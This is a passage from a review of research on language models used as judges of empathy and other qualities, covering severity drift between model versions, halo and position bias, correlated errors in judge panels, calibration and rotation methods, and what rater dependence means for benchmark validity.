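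On the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, the judges' average severity differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below it. These differences did not show up in the judges' correlations with the human scores, which were similar for all 12, from 0.47 to 0.56. On the English essays, the standard deviation of the judges' severity was 8 to 15 times that implied by the gap between two trained human raters.

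Five comparisons involved an older and a newer model from the same company.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a school replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6, a class whose writing had not changed would appear to lose 133 points. The direction was also unpredictable. One Sonnet update made the judge more lenient, and the next made it stricter. Sunkavalli used all the models through one online service, so changes in the service's software may have contributed. The provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, so it never scored the English essays.

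Agreement with the human scores clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement.

Rewording the rubric only slightly changed the judges' order from lenient to strict for the Portuguese essays (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.89), but changed it more for the English ones (τ = 0.56). Asking for one overall score for the Portuguese essays instead of five separate ones also moved some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. A correction for severity may therefore stop working when the rubric changes.

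#### A reversed result on halo

Sunkavalli first compared the halo effect in the judges' scores for the Portuguese essays with that in trained people's scores for the English ones. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between scores for separate qualities after the Rasch model had accounted for essay quality and rater severity. This correlation averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the people, which narrowly supported the prediction that judges would show more halo.

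In a later check, the judges and the people rated the same two sets of English essays with the same criteria, and the result reversed. The judges' median was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, while the two human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the check was not pre-registered.

Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when six cheaper judges scored each quality in a separate request. Separate requests might also have made the judges' scores for empathy and understanding more distinct in the mental health study by Badawi and colleagues.

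### Larger and newer judges

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether a better model is also a better judge, as developers often assume. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 to rate answers in four datasets with human labels.

Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only two showed a significant gain after correction for the number of tests. Both compared the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 61.7 percent between these two models. On another dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest. None of the MiniMax updates produced a significant change.

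The MiniMax versions may still have given different verdicts, because the statistical test compares how many errors an update fixes with how many new ones it introduces. An update that fixed 30 errors and introduced 30 others would leave accuracy unchanged but alter 60 verdicts. To measure consistency between versions, researchers would also have to report how many verdicts changed.

Yang and colleagues measured how often a judge changed its choice when they reversed the order of two answers. On LLMBar, the rate was 32.0 percent for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 11.7 and 14.7 percent for the MiniMax models. The newest MiniMax model, M2.7, was at the top of that range, so newer versions did not steadily reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues also found that a judge's errors tend to recur, so asking the same judge repeatedly would not solve the problem either.

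### Why a repeatable judge can still be wrong

Repeating a rating can reveal only errors that change from run to run. A judge that always overrates the warmth of long responses can still give the same scores each time.

In Sunkavalli's essay scores, random variation between runs had a variance of 1,877, or a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging three runs would reduce that standard deviation to about 25. The judges' differences in severity and in their reactions to particular prompts and essays had a combined variance of 7,764, or a standard deviation of about 88 points. Averaging runs would not reduce these differences, because each judge's severity and preferences stay the same from run to run.

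Turning off random sampling does not make a judge more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were 58.4, 69.3 and 79.2 percent accurate at recognising unfaithful summaries without sampling, compared with averages of 59.1, 69.8 and 79.4 percent for single runs with it.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports an extreme example of consistent scores that agree poorly with human ratings, from two small, older judges. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3 percent of 300 answers exactly the same score on all three runs, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3 percent. Their correlations with the average ratings of nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, and Llama's scores were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The people agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so noise in their ratings does not explain the judges' low correlations. Larger judges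 would probably match human ratings better, but their consistency alone would not show that they do.

A judge can also be consistent because it applies a clear standard that other judges do not share. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess the same answers in six languages. Many of the answers gave advice or made decisions on matters such as credit scores, visas and hiring. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed moderately with itself across languages on whether these answers were safe (alpha = 0.58), but the alpha between the six judges in English was −0.04.

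Haiku rated most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly rated them safe. Both positions are defensible, and having Haiku rate the answers again would not settle which one the evaluator wants. The judges agreed more on answers to requests involving violence and other obvious harms, with an alpha of 0.60 in English.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested ten rewritten versions of each answer in English. GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts on them matched in 98.9 percent of comparisons, but alpha was only 0.13 because the model called nearly everything safe. Some rewrites were deliberately more cautious or more enthusiastic than the original, so a changed verdict was not always a mistake. The test therefore measured more than whether a judge repeats its score for the same text.

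The counselling study by Kiuchi and colleagues shows the same problem in recent judges. Fifteen counselling experts rated the 18 sessions, with eight to ten experts per session. All four judges scored overall quality higher than the experts did on a five-point scale, and the gap ranged from 1.17 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These gaps remained after the researchers averaged each judge's three runs, and the judges with the most repeatable scores were not always closest to the experts. For empathy, Claude Opus 4.8's scores did not differ significantly from the experts' in any of the three groups of sessions, while Claude Fable 5's were 0.62 points higher on average.

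## Averaging, calibrating and selecting raters

Evaluators who cannot find one trustworthy rater can average several, correct a rater's scores against human ratings, or give more weight to the raters they trust most. Each method removes a particular kind of error but relies on an assumption that is sometimes false for empathy ratings.

### Averaging and the Spearman-Brown formula

Averaging removes errors that vary randomly between raters. If one judge happens to overrate a reply and another underrates it, their mistakes partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average will be:

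R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between two individual raters' scores, and k is the number of raters. If five judges' empathy scores correlate at 0.50 with one another, R is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. The averages from a second panel of five similar judges would therefore correlate at about 0.83 with the first panel's.

Evaluators can also use the formula to estimate how many raters a study needs. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, applies it to existing human ratings. Two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39, but the average of eight ratings has a predicted reliability of 0.84. Keeman and Keeman's three judges had an average ICC of 0.30 for empathy, so an evaluator would need seven such judges to reach a reliability of 0.75.

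Spearman-Brown assumes that the raters are interchangeable, meaning that every pair agrees about equally well. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five judge models that rated emotional-support conversations. Single judges correlated at 0.47 to 0.63, which gave a projected reliability of about 0.84 for the panel. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because the judges came from different companies and were not really interchangeable.

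The projection also used only the correlations between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and each of the other judges. In a separate test on 74 conversations between people, Claude's correlations with three other judges averaged 0.80, but the correlations among those three averaged only 0.71. Using only Claude's correlations can therefore make a panel look more reliable than it is.

#### Reliability is not accuracy

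The 0.83 describes how reliably the panel measures whatever its members have in common, which may include a shared bias. Suppose each judge's scores have a variance of 1, and half of that variance is common to all five judges. If the shared half all comes from true empathy, the panel's average correlates at 0.91 with true empathy. If 0.3 comes from true empathy and 0.2 from a shared bias toward long replies, the correlation is only 0.71. Any two judges' scores correlate at 0.50 in both cases, so the formula gives 0.83 for both.

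In Huang and colleagues' conversations between people, the four judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.85, but Claude's average scores correlated at only 0.17 with the empathy ratings that people seeking support gave their supporters. Most of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and Claude's average covered qualities besides empathy, so a high correlation was unlikely. Still, the judges' agreement with one another did not show that they would agree with the people seeking support.

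### When judges make the same mistakes

If each rating has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two raters correlate at ρ, the average of k ratings has an error variance of:

σ² × [1 + (k − 1) × ρ] / k

Averaging five ratings with independent errors leaves 20 percent of a single rating's error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging leaves (1 + 4 × 0.7)/5, or 76 percent, about the same as averaging 1.3 independent ratings. With that correlation, an unlimited number of raters would still leave 70 percent.

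A judge makes especially similar errors when asked the same question again. Yang and colleagues formed juries by sampling one model several times and taking the majority verdict. On LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3 percent with one vote to 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five, a total gain of about eight of the 419 pairs. Errors within the juries had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

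The Qwen3 1.7B example is an odd test of voting because the judge is right less than half the time, so a majority of independent votes should be less accurate than a single vote. With five independent votes, the majority would have been right only about 43 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues' wider comparison is more convincing. Predictions of the juries' accuracy that assumed independent votes were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 points for predictions that allowed for correlated errors.

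Using different models helps more, but less than the number of judges suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main dataset, the models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

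The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent predicted for independent judges. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But Kohli needed the human labels to identify the best member. An evaluator without labels might choose a worse one, so a panel can still be safer.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a smaller but still serious loss among ten open-weight judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21 on pairs from RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors, so choosing judges from different companies may not be enough.

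Studies sometimes calculate the effective number of judges from the correlation between the judges' scores rather than between their errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) appears to do this when it converts average correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 among 13 judges into about 2.0 and 1.4 effective judges. Good judges' scores should correlate because they recognise the same good replies. Only human ratings or another outside standard can show how much of the correlation comes from shared errors.

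#### Shared leniency

Averaging removes leniency only if some judges are too generous and others are too strict. In the mental health study by Badawi and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini all rated empathy higher than the experts did, by 0.64, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.58 points respectively. Their average would still be about 0.69 points too high. Adding more judges with the same tendency would reduce the random error in that average but would not correct the leniency.

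In Keeman and Keeman's study, Claude scored empathy lower than the psychologist did and the other two judges scored it higher, so averaging all three left a bias of only 0.21 points.

### Calibrating against human ratings

Calibration can remove leniency that all the judges share. People rate a sample of replies that the judge has also rated, and the evaluator subtracts the average difference from the judge's other scores. This works if the judge's bias is about the same for every reply. Badawi and colleagues give an idealised example in which a judge scores five sources of replies exactly 0.8 points higher than experts do, so subtracting 0.8 gives perfect agreement.

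With real scores, subtracting a model's average bias removes only part of its error. GPT-4o's mean squared error for empathy in the same study was 1.391. Removing its average bias of 0.817 points would reduce this by 0.817², to about 0.72, so the typical error on one reply would fall from 1.18 points to 0.85. Claude's average bias for understanding was only 0.03 points, so subtracting it would hardly change the scores, even though they typically differed from the experts' by 1.04 points.

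Another problem is that subtracting 0.82 would cap GPT-4o's scores at 4.18 out of 5. The experts gave Llama 3.1 8B's replies an average of 4.36 for empathy, and four other models also averaged above 4.18. The correction would make GPT-4o's overall average right but underrate the best models.

A straight line can correct a scale that a judge stretches as well as shifts. In the Japanese study by She and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash spread its average scores for four models over a much wider range than the crowdworkers did. The line that best fits the two sets of averages is:

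corrected score = 2.41 + 0.35 × Gemini's score

Adjusting Gemini's scores with a fitted line brings all four averages within about 0.2 points of the crowdworkers', compared with raw errors of up to 0.97. Four points are too few to test the line properly, and the line can't recover differences between conversations that Gemini scored the same. Gemini gave all 100 of GPT o3-pro's conversations a 5, so they all get an adjusted score of 4.16.

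A linear correction cannot fit a curved distortion, however much data is available, and more flexible corrections usually need more data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) found that with 100 paired ratings, a linear correction reproduced the distribution of reference scores about twice as well as a neural network did. Morandi describes the reference scores as human, but they come from UltraFeedback, whose labels *RoPoLL* attributes to GPT-4. The experiment therefore tested whether calibration could make one set of scores resemble another, not whether it brings a judge closer to people.

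#### Correcting a pass rate

Some evaluators want to know what share of replies is good enough, not the average score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction from medical testing:

true pass rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of replies that the judge passes, q₁ is the share of good replies it passes, and q₀ is the share of bad replies it fails. Researchers estimate q₁ and q₀ from a sample with human labels. If a judge passes 60 percent of a chatbot's replies, with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.7, the corrected rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent.

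In one example, Lee and colleagues need about 200 human labels to get a 95 percent confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. This case is unusually favourable because the corrected pass rate is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. The 50 percent example would need about 640 labels by their variance formula, even with unlimited judge scores.

The method also assumes that people agree on the correct label or have a rule for settling disagreements. That rule matters a great deal for empathy, because a judge calibrated to experts would mark down advice that some recipients welcome, and one calibrated to recipients might reward flattery.

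#### Bias that depends on the chatbot

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that calibrating a judge once and applying the same correction to every chatbot can reverse a comparison. Suppose 50 percent of chatbot A's replies and 45 percent of chatbot B's are truly empathetic. The judge passes 90 percent of the empathetic replies from both. It fails 70 percent of A's unempathetic replies but only 50 percent of B's, because B's sound warmer. It therefore passes 60 percent of all A's replies and 68 percent of B's. Applying A's correction to both gives 50 percent for A and 63 percent for B, so the worse chatbot appears 13 points better.

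Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, when a judge marked two models' answers to biology questions. In simulations, a shared correction sometimes produced worse comparisons than the uncorrected scores. A safer method uses a separate human sample for each chatbot:

estimate = human average in sample + λ × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average in sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's scores predict the human ratings. If λ is 1, the method is the same as subtracting a separate offset for each chatbot. If the judge's scores don't predict the human ratings, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human ratings.

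Separate offsets can correct self-preference in a chatbot's average score, but not a bias that varies from reply to reply. If a judge overrates warm but dangerous replies to people in crisis and underrates blunt replies to everyone else, its average bias could be zero, so the offset would be zero too and the dangerous replies would keep their high scores.

An offset may also stop working when the judge or the benchmark changes. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered Sunkavalli's average essay score by 133 points, so an offset made for 4.5 would have been badly wrong for 4.6. In another study, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five judges on general conversations but one of the strictest on mental health conversations. Applying its offset from the general conversations to the mental health ones would have moved its scores further from the panel's average.

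### Rotating the judges

The Gemini 3 Flash result comes from Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, who propose a cheaper way to get a panel's average score. Instead of every judge scoring everything, the judges take turns:

1. The evaluator chooses a panel and shuffles the test scenarios.
2. The first judge scores the chatbot's reply to the first scenario, the second judge scores the next, and so on.
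3. After the last judge's turn, the cycle starts again with the first.
4. The evaluator averages all the scores for each chatbot.

Suppose one judge scores a chatbot 0.5 points above the panel's average, another scores it at the average, and a third scores it 0.5 points below. If each judge scores two of six scenarios, their offsets add up to zero. This takes six scores per chatbot, compared with 18 if every judge scored every reply. Shuffling the scenarios matters because, in an ordered list, one judge might get most of the scenarios about grief.

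Zhu and colleagues tested the method on MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated mental health sessions scored on qualities including empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Five models both took part in the sessions and served as judges. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to Qwen 2.5 7B's sessions, with five scores per scenario. It leaves out variation between scenarios, which is the same for every method.

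| How judges are assigned | Error variance | Typical error on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | σ²(j) + [σ²(g) + σ²(e)] / nB | 0.72 |
| A random judge scores each session | [σ²(g) + σ²(j) + σ²(e)] / nB | 0.056 |
| All five judges score each session | [5σ²(g) + σ²(e)] / nB | 0.051 |
| Judges rotate | [σ²(g) + σ²(e)] / nB | 0.032 |

Here σ²(j) is the variance of the judges' offsets (0.523), σ²(g) is the variance between repeated sessions on the same scenario (0.100), and σ²(e) is the remaining variance (0.159). There are 50 scenarios (n) and five scores per scenario (B). Rotation is better than having all five judges score the same session because the five scores come from five different sessions, which gives a better sample of the chatbot's behaviour. However, rotation requires generating those extra sessions, and Zhu and colleagues count only the cost of judging.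 With one score per scenario, rotation needs no extra sessions.

Almost all of the improvement comes from using more than one judge. On MindEval, a single judge's top model differed from the full panel's in 20 percent of simulated samples, but this never happened with any of the three panel methods. Rotation had a clearer advantage on MT-Bench, where the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51 percent of samples with one judge, 33 percent with random judges, 27 percent with all five and 20 percent with rotation.

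These figures measure agreement with the full panel, not with people. Rotation cancels differences within the panel but keeps any bias the whole panel shares and part of each judge's self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on MindEval, about 0.50 points ahead of GPT-5.2. Without the scores that Claude and GPT-5.2 gave as judges, its lead calculated from the published averages falls to 0.25. An evaluator could avoid self-preference by choosing judges that are not being evaluated.

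Rotation also works poorly for finding individual dangerous replies, because each reply's score depends on which judge scored it. In Keeman and Keeman's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash found boundary failures in 5.4 percent of the relevant messages, compared with 28.6 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. If the study's three judges rotated, Gemini alone would score a third of the messages.

### Giving judges different weights

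Keeman and Keeman argue that equal weights are unsafe when one judge has a serious weakness. Gemini scored crisis handling 1.89 points higher than the psychologist did, though the comparison covered only about 11 messages. An equal average would include a third of that error, so they weighted the judges separately for each quality.

| Judge | Empathy | Crisis handling | Advice safety | Boundary safety |
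|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The weights stayed nearly equal for tone consistency and affective complexity. Claude got the most weight for empathy because its scores agreed best with the psychologist's (ICC of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for the equal average). The new weights reduced the average empathy bias from +0.21 to +0.01 and the average size of errors in crisis handling from 0.74 to 0.52 points.

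The near-zero empathy bias is weak evidence that the weights are right, because many other weights would also balance Claude's low scores against the other judges' high ones. The researchers also used the psychologist's ratings to help choose the weights, so comparing the weighted scores with those ratings is not an independent test.

The study's results support equal weights for some qualities. For advice safety, the equally weighted average had an ICC of 0.53 with the psychologist, while individual judges had ICCs of 0.46 to 0.49. For affective complexity, the average's ICC was 0.66 and the best judge's was 0.60. The case against equal weights is strongest for empathy and crisis handling, where one judge agreed with the psychologist more closely than the average did.

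A more basic objection is that one expert, who also helped design the rubric, sets the standard. A different psychologist might have justified different weights. Keeman and Keeman also considered the psychologist too lenient about medical advice and emotional dependence, so they favoured stricter judges on those qualities. That may be sensible for a safety test, but the target then reflects the researchers' opinions as well as the expert's.

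No set of weights can correct an error that every judge makes, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores. For empathy, all three judges gave at least a 4 to the warm but inadequate reply to someone at risk of self-harm, which the psychologist scored 0. Any weighted average of the judges' scores is therefore at least 4.

#### Weights without human ratings

Researchers can also weight judges by how well they agree with the rest of the panel. When *CoEval* (2026) added six judges that scored at random to a panel of four, the plain average's accuracy fell to 0.16, but an average weighted by agreement stayed at 0.25. *Who can we trust?* (2026) instead estimates how sharply and consistently each judge separates pairs of texts. On news summaries, this estimate correlated at 0.72 with how well the judges' rankings matched people's.

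Both methods can find broken judges with little effort, but they assume that the majority, or the most consistent judge, is usually right. This could harm empathy scoring. If most of a panel scores flattery as empathy, a judge that correctly marks flattery down will disagree with the others and be given less weight.

Weighting raters better also does little to correct the errors they share. Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

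### Cost and suitability

The table compares the cost of scoring 1,000 replies. The human sample sizes for estimating offsets assume that a judge's errors vary as much as GPT-4o's did for empathy in Badawi and colleagues' study. With that much variation, 100 human ratings are enough to estimate the judge's average bias to within about 0.17 points, and 400 to within about 0.08.

| Remedy | Error it removes | Assumption | Judge scores | Human ratings |
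|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average five runs of one judge | Random variation between runs | The runs' errors are independent | 5,000 | None |
| Average five judges | Errors that differ between judges | The judges' errors are mostly independent | 5,000 | None |
| Rotate five judges | Differences in leniency within the panel | The panel's average is a fair standard | 1,000 | None |
| Subtract one offset | Constant leniency | Bias is the same for every reply | 1,000 | 100–400 |
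| Subtract an offset for each chatbot | Leniency that depends on the chatbot | Each sample represents that chatbot's replies | 1,000 | 100–400 per chatbot |
| Weight three judges by quality | One judge's weakness on one quality | The human standard is sound and at least one judge is good | 3,000 | A sample for every quality |

Running the same judge repeatedly is rarely the best use of money. In Huang and colleagues' study, scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between runs of the same judge. Rotating judges suits an evaluator who only wants to rank chatbots, provided that none of the judges is also being ranked. A clinic that requires a minimum average score needs human calibration for each chatbot it considers. To find individual dangerous replies, it is safer to have several judges read every reply and have a person check any reply that even one judge marks as unsafe,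 although this will produce more false alarms.

Human ratings take a lot of time, but a calibration sample can be fairly small. At the pace of Badawi and colleagues' experts, rating 100 replies from each of ten chatbots would take 8 to 17 hours, a tenth of the time needed for their full set of conversations. More careful ratings would take longer, and using several experts per reply would multiply the total hours.

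Evaluators can also combine the remedies by rotating judges to get a cheap panel average, then calibrating it against human ratings for each chatbot. The responses that humans rate must be divided among the judges in the same proportions as in the full test, or the offset will reflect a different mix of judges.

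## What rater dependence means for benchmark validity

Averaging and calibration both need a standard, such as a panel's average or a set of expert ratings, and someone can always ask why that standard is the right one. The answer affects whether a benchmark's scores are valid. The argument against the validity of empathy scores has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scores change when only the rater changes.
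2. The texts stay the same, so the quality being measured has not changed.
3. No rater has a better claim than the others to be right.
4. Therefore the scores do not measure the quality alone. They also reflect the rater.

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores depend on the rater. For example, a rater who scores every model too high by the same amount still ranks them in the right order. How much the rater's influence matters depends on what the scores are used to claim, and each premise of the argument for rater dependence has exceptions.

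### Scores under a different judge

Some of the largest changes in score come from a test of realism. Developers often use a language model to imitate a human user so that they can test a chatbot without recruiting people. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how human these simulated users sound. In one of its measures, a judge model compares a simulated user's messages with a real user's and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. When the researchers used GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the chatbot and changed only the judge, the average score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81. GPT-4o itself gave the highest average. When they kept the same judge and repeated the benchmark with different random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.016.

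In another measure, the judge chooses whether the simulated or the real user sounds more human. GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the simulated user more than half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet chose it about half the time or less. Depending on the judge, an evaluator could therefore conclude that GPT-4o sounds more human than people do or that it doesn't.

Hathidara and colleagues say that the choice of judge can also change the order of the models. That is plausible, but this experiment included only one simulated user, so it could not show a change in order or whether GPT-4o's high score for itself was due to leniency or self-preference.

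Rankings sometimes stay the same when the judge changes. In EMPATH, GPT-5.4 scored conversations lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did but ranked the three chatbots in the same order, although a stricter rubric changed that order. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) found similar stability for novelty in *AlienBench*. Ten language models described alien creatures, and three judges checked ten features of each creature, such as how it moves and senses. A feature earns a point only if it differs in kind from what is typical of animals on Earth, so rolling earns a point for movement but having six legs does not.

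The researchers then compared each judge's ranking of the ten models with the ranking from the other two judges. The rank correlations were 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.99 for GPT-5.4. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.9 in advance, so Claude narrowly missed it, although they write in the paper's main text that all three judges passed. Rewording the request to the models changed the rankings more than changing the judge did. The median rank correlation between two wordings was 0.75, though some of the difference was probably noise, since each model wrote only ten descriptions per new wording.

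AlienBench's rules leave judges little to interpret, and its models' average scores range widely, from 3.28 to 6.55 out of 10. Empathy benchmarks often have vaguer rubrics and closer scores. In the German benchmark *MÖVE*, where judges have to interpret more, three judges rated the same 200 answers on each of several measures, such as faithfulness to the source. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, and the average rank correlations were almost the same, from 0.43 to 0.68. If the judges had differed only in leniency, the rank correlations would have been much higher than alpha. The judges therefore disagreed about which answers were better, although this doesn't show that they would have ranked the models differently.

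### When a new judge is a better judge

When a new judge scores the same texts differently, the new scores may be more accurate. A more capable judge might detect that a reply misreads someone's grief, where a weaker judge detected only its gentle tone. The scores would then differ because the new judge measures empathy better, so the disagreement would be no reason to distrust the new scores.

More capable models are better judges of some things. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, kappa with the correct labels was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, the same three models scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. Noise in people's votes may hide some progress, but the results give little reason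 to assume that a newer model is a better judge of empathy, which, like preference, has no answer key.

Rewriting the rubric can help show whether judges disagree because the question is vague or because one judge is weak. Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric for emotional support so that judges could count specific things in a reply. This reduced the spread between strong judges' scores by 85 percent but barely changed the scores of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. Apparently, the strong judges had disagreed because the original question was vague, while Qwen could not apply even the clearer one. Disagreement from Qwen would therefore be weak evidence against the other judges' scores. But a rubric based on counting can also narrow what is measured, as EMPATH's strict rubric may have done.

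A more direct test is to edit the texts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid judge has to meet two conditions. It should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and change its verdict when an edit changes that quality. They define two measures:

- S is the share of irrelevant edits after which the judge keeps its verdict.
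- R is the share of relevant edits after which it changes its verdict.

A judge needs both a high S and a high R. One that gives every text the same score has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The researchers adjusted each judge's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90. At an average S of 0.945, R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the edits that mattered. The judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader ("all basins" instead of "this basin") than when it made a claim more certain ("substantially and consistently improves" instead of "may improve").

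The same test would work for empathy. Suppose someone writes that they are dreading a visit to their father, and a reply says "It sounds like you're dreading seeing him." Putting the reply in bold should not change its empathy score, but changing "dreading" to "looking forward to" should lower it sharply. If a new judge passes this test more often than the old one, its different scores are probably an improvement.

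### Experts, recipients and outcomes

The premise that no rater is more correct than another is most plausible when a benchmark doesn't define "empathy". Raters could be judged against three credible standards, but each suits a different question.

Experts can explain their criteria, apply them to replies from any source and mark down flattery. If a benchmark is meant to measure whether chatbots follow the principles of good listening, trained experts are the natural standard. Disagreements among them are then a problem to solve through training or a clearer rubric.

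If the claim is that a chatbot makes people feel understood, the people who received its replies are the natural raters, although politeness and expectations about AI can bias their ratings.

A clinic may care less about either opinion than about outcomes, such as whether people are less distressed a week later or seek help when they need it. Outcomes do not depend on anyone's idea of empathy, but they are slow to measure. Randomly assigning people to two chatbots could show which one helps more, but not whether the reason was empathy or something else, such as better advice.

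The third premise is therefore too broad, because some raters do have a better claim to judge once the benchmark states what its scores are supposed to mean. Chen and colleagues point out that modern measurement theory treats validity as a property of how people interpret scores, not of the test alone. For example, the same expert ratings could be valid evidence that a reply follows a listening guide but poor evidence that it comforted anyone.

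### Is correlation with human ratings enough?

The usual test of a judge model is a comparison with human ratings. Huang and colleagues argue that this no longer suffices for emotional support, for several reasons:

- People agree poorly about the quality of conversations, even with 100 ratings per item.
- Some disagreement follows raters' identity and culture, so averaging doesn't remove it.
- Other researchers can repeat only about 5 percent of human evaluations in language research.
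- People tend to favour long and fluent replies, and a judge that matches their ratings inherits this bias.

The estimated limit of human agreement is a correlation of about 0.45. If this is the correlation between two individual raters, it is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the average of ten such raters has a reliability of 0.89 by the Spearman-Brown formula. Cultural differences are harder to address, because if two groups want different things from a supportive reply, even a very precise average of their ratings may describe neither group.

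A judge could also agree with people fairly often without responding to what the answers mean. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of answers, such as their length, and one of these matched 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench.

Huang and colleagues propose three other tests, which they call certificates. Judges from different companies should rank the models similarly, the main findings should hold with other judges, and the scores should reproduce a known order of older and newer models by capability. Their instrument passed all three. But an instrument could pass the first two even if its judges all mistook warmth for empathy, and the third shows that scores rise with general capability, which is not empathy.

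*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that the best LLM judge was about as close to human raters as they were to one another on task quality, but not on two more subjective rubrics. The models generally agreed with one another more than with people. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates do not replace a study in which people apply the same rubric. Human ratings remain necessary, but a correlation with them is only one piece of evidence of validity, and it applies to the kind of people who gave the ratings.

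### Reliable judges that are wrong

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from their 21 judges and found that highly reliable judges can still be consistently biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992. But when the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favoured one position about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62.5 percent of the time.

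The study also shows that validating a judge for one quality is weak evidence that it can judge another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Such changes in rank exaggerate the differences between judges, because kappa on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. Still, a judge that does well on general preferences may be poor at recognising correct answers, and neither benchmark tests how well it recognises empathy.

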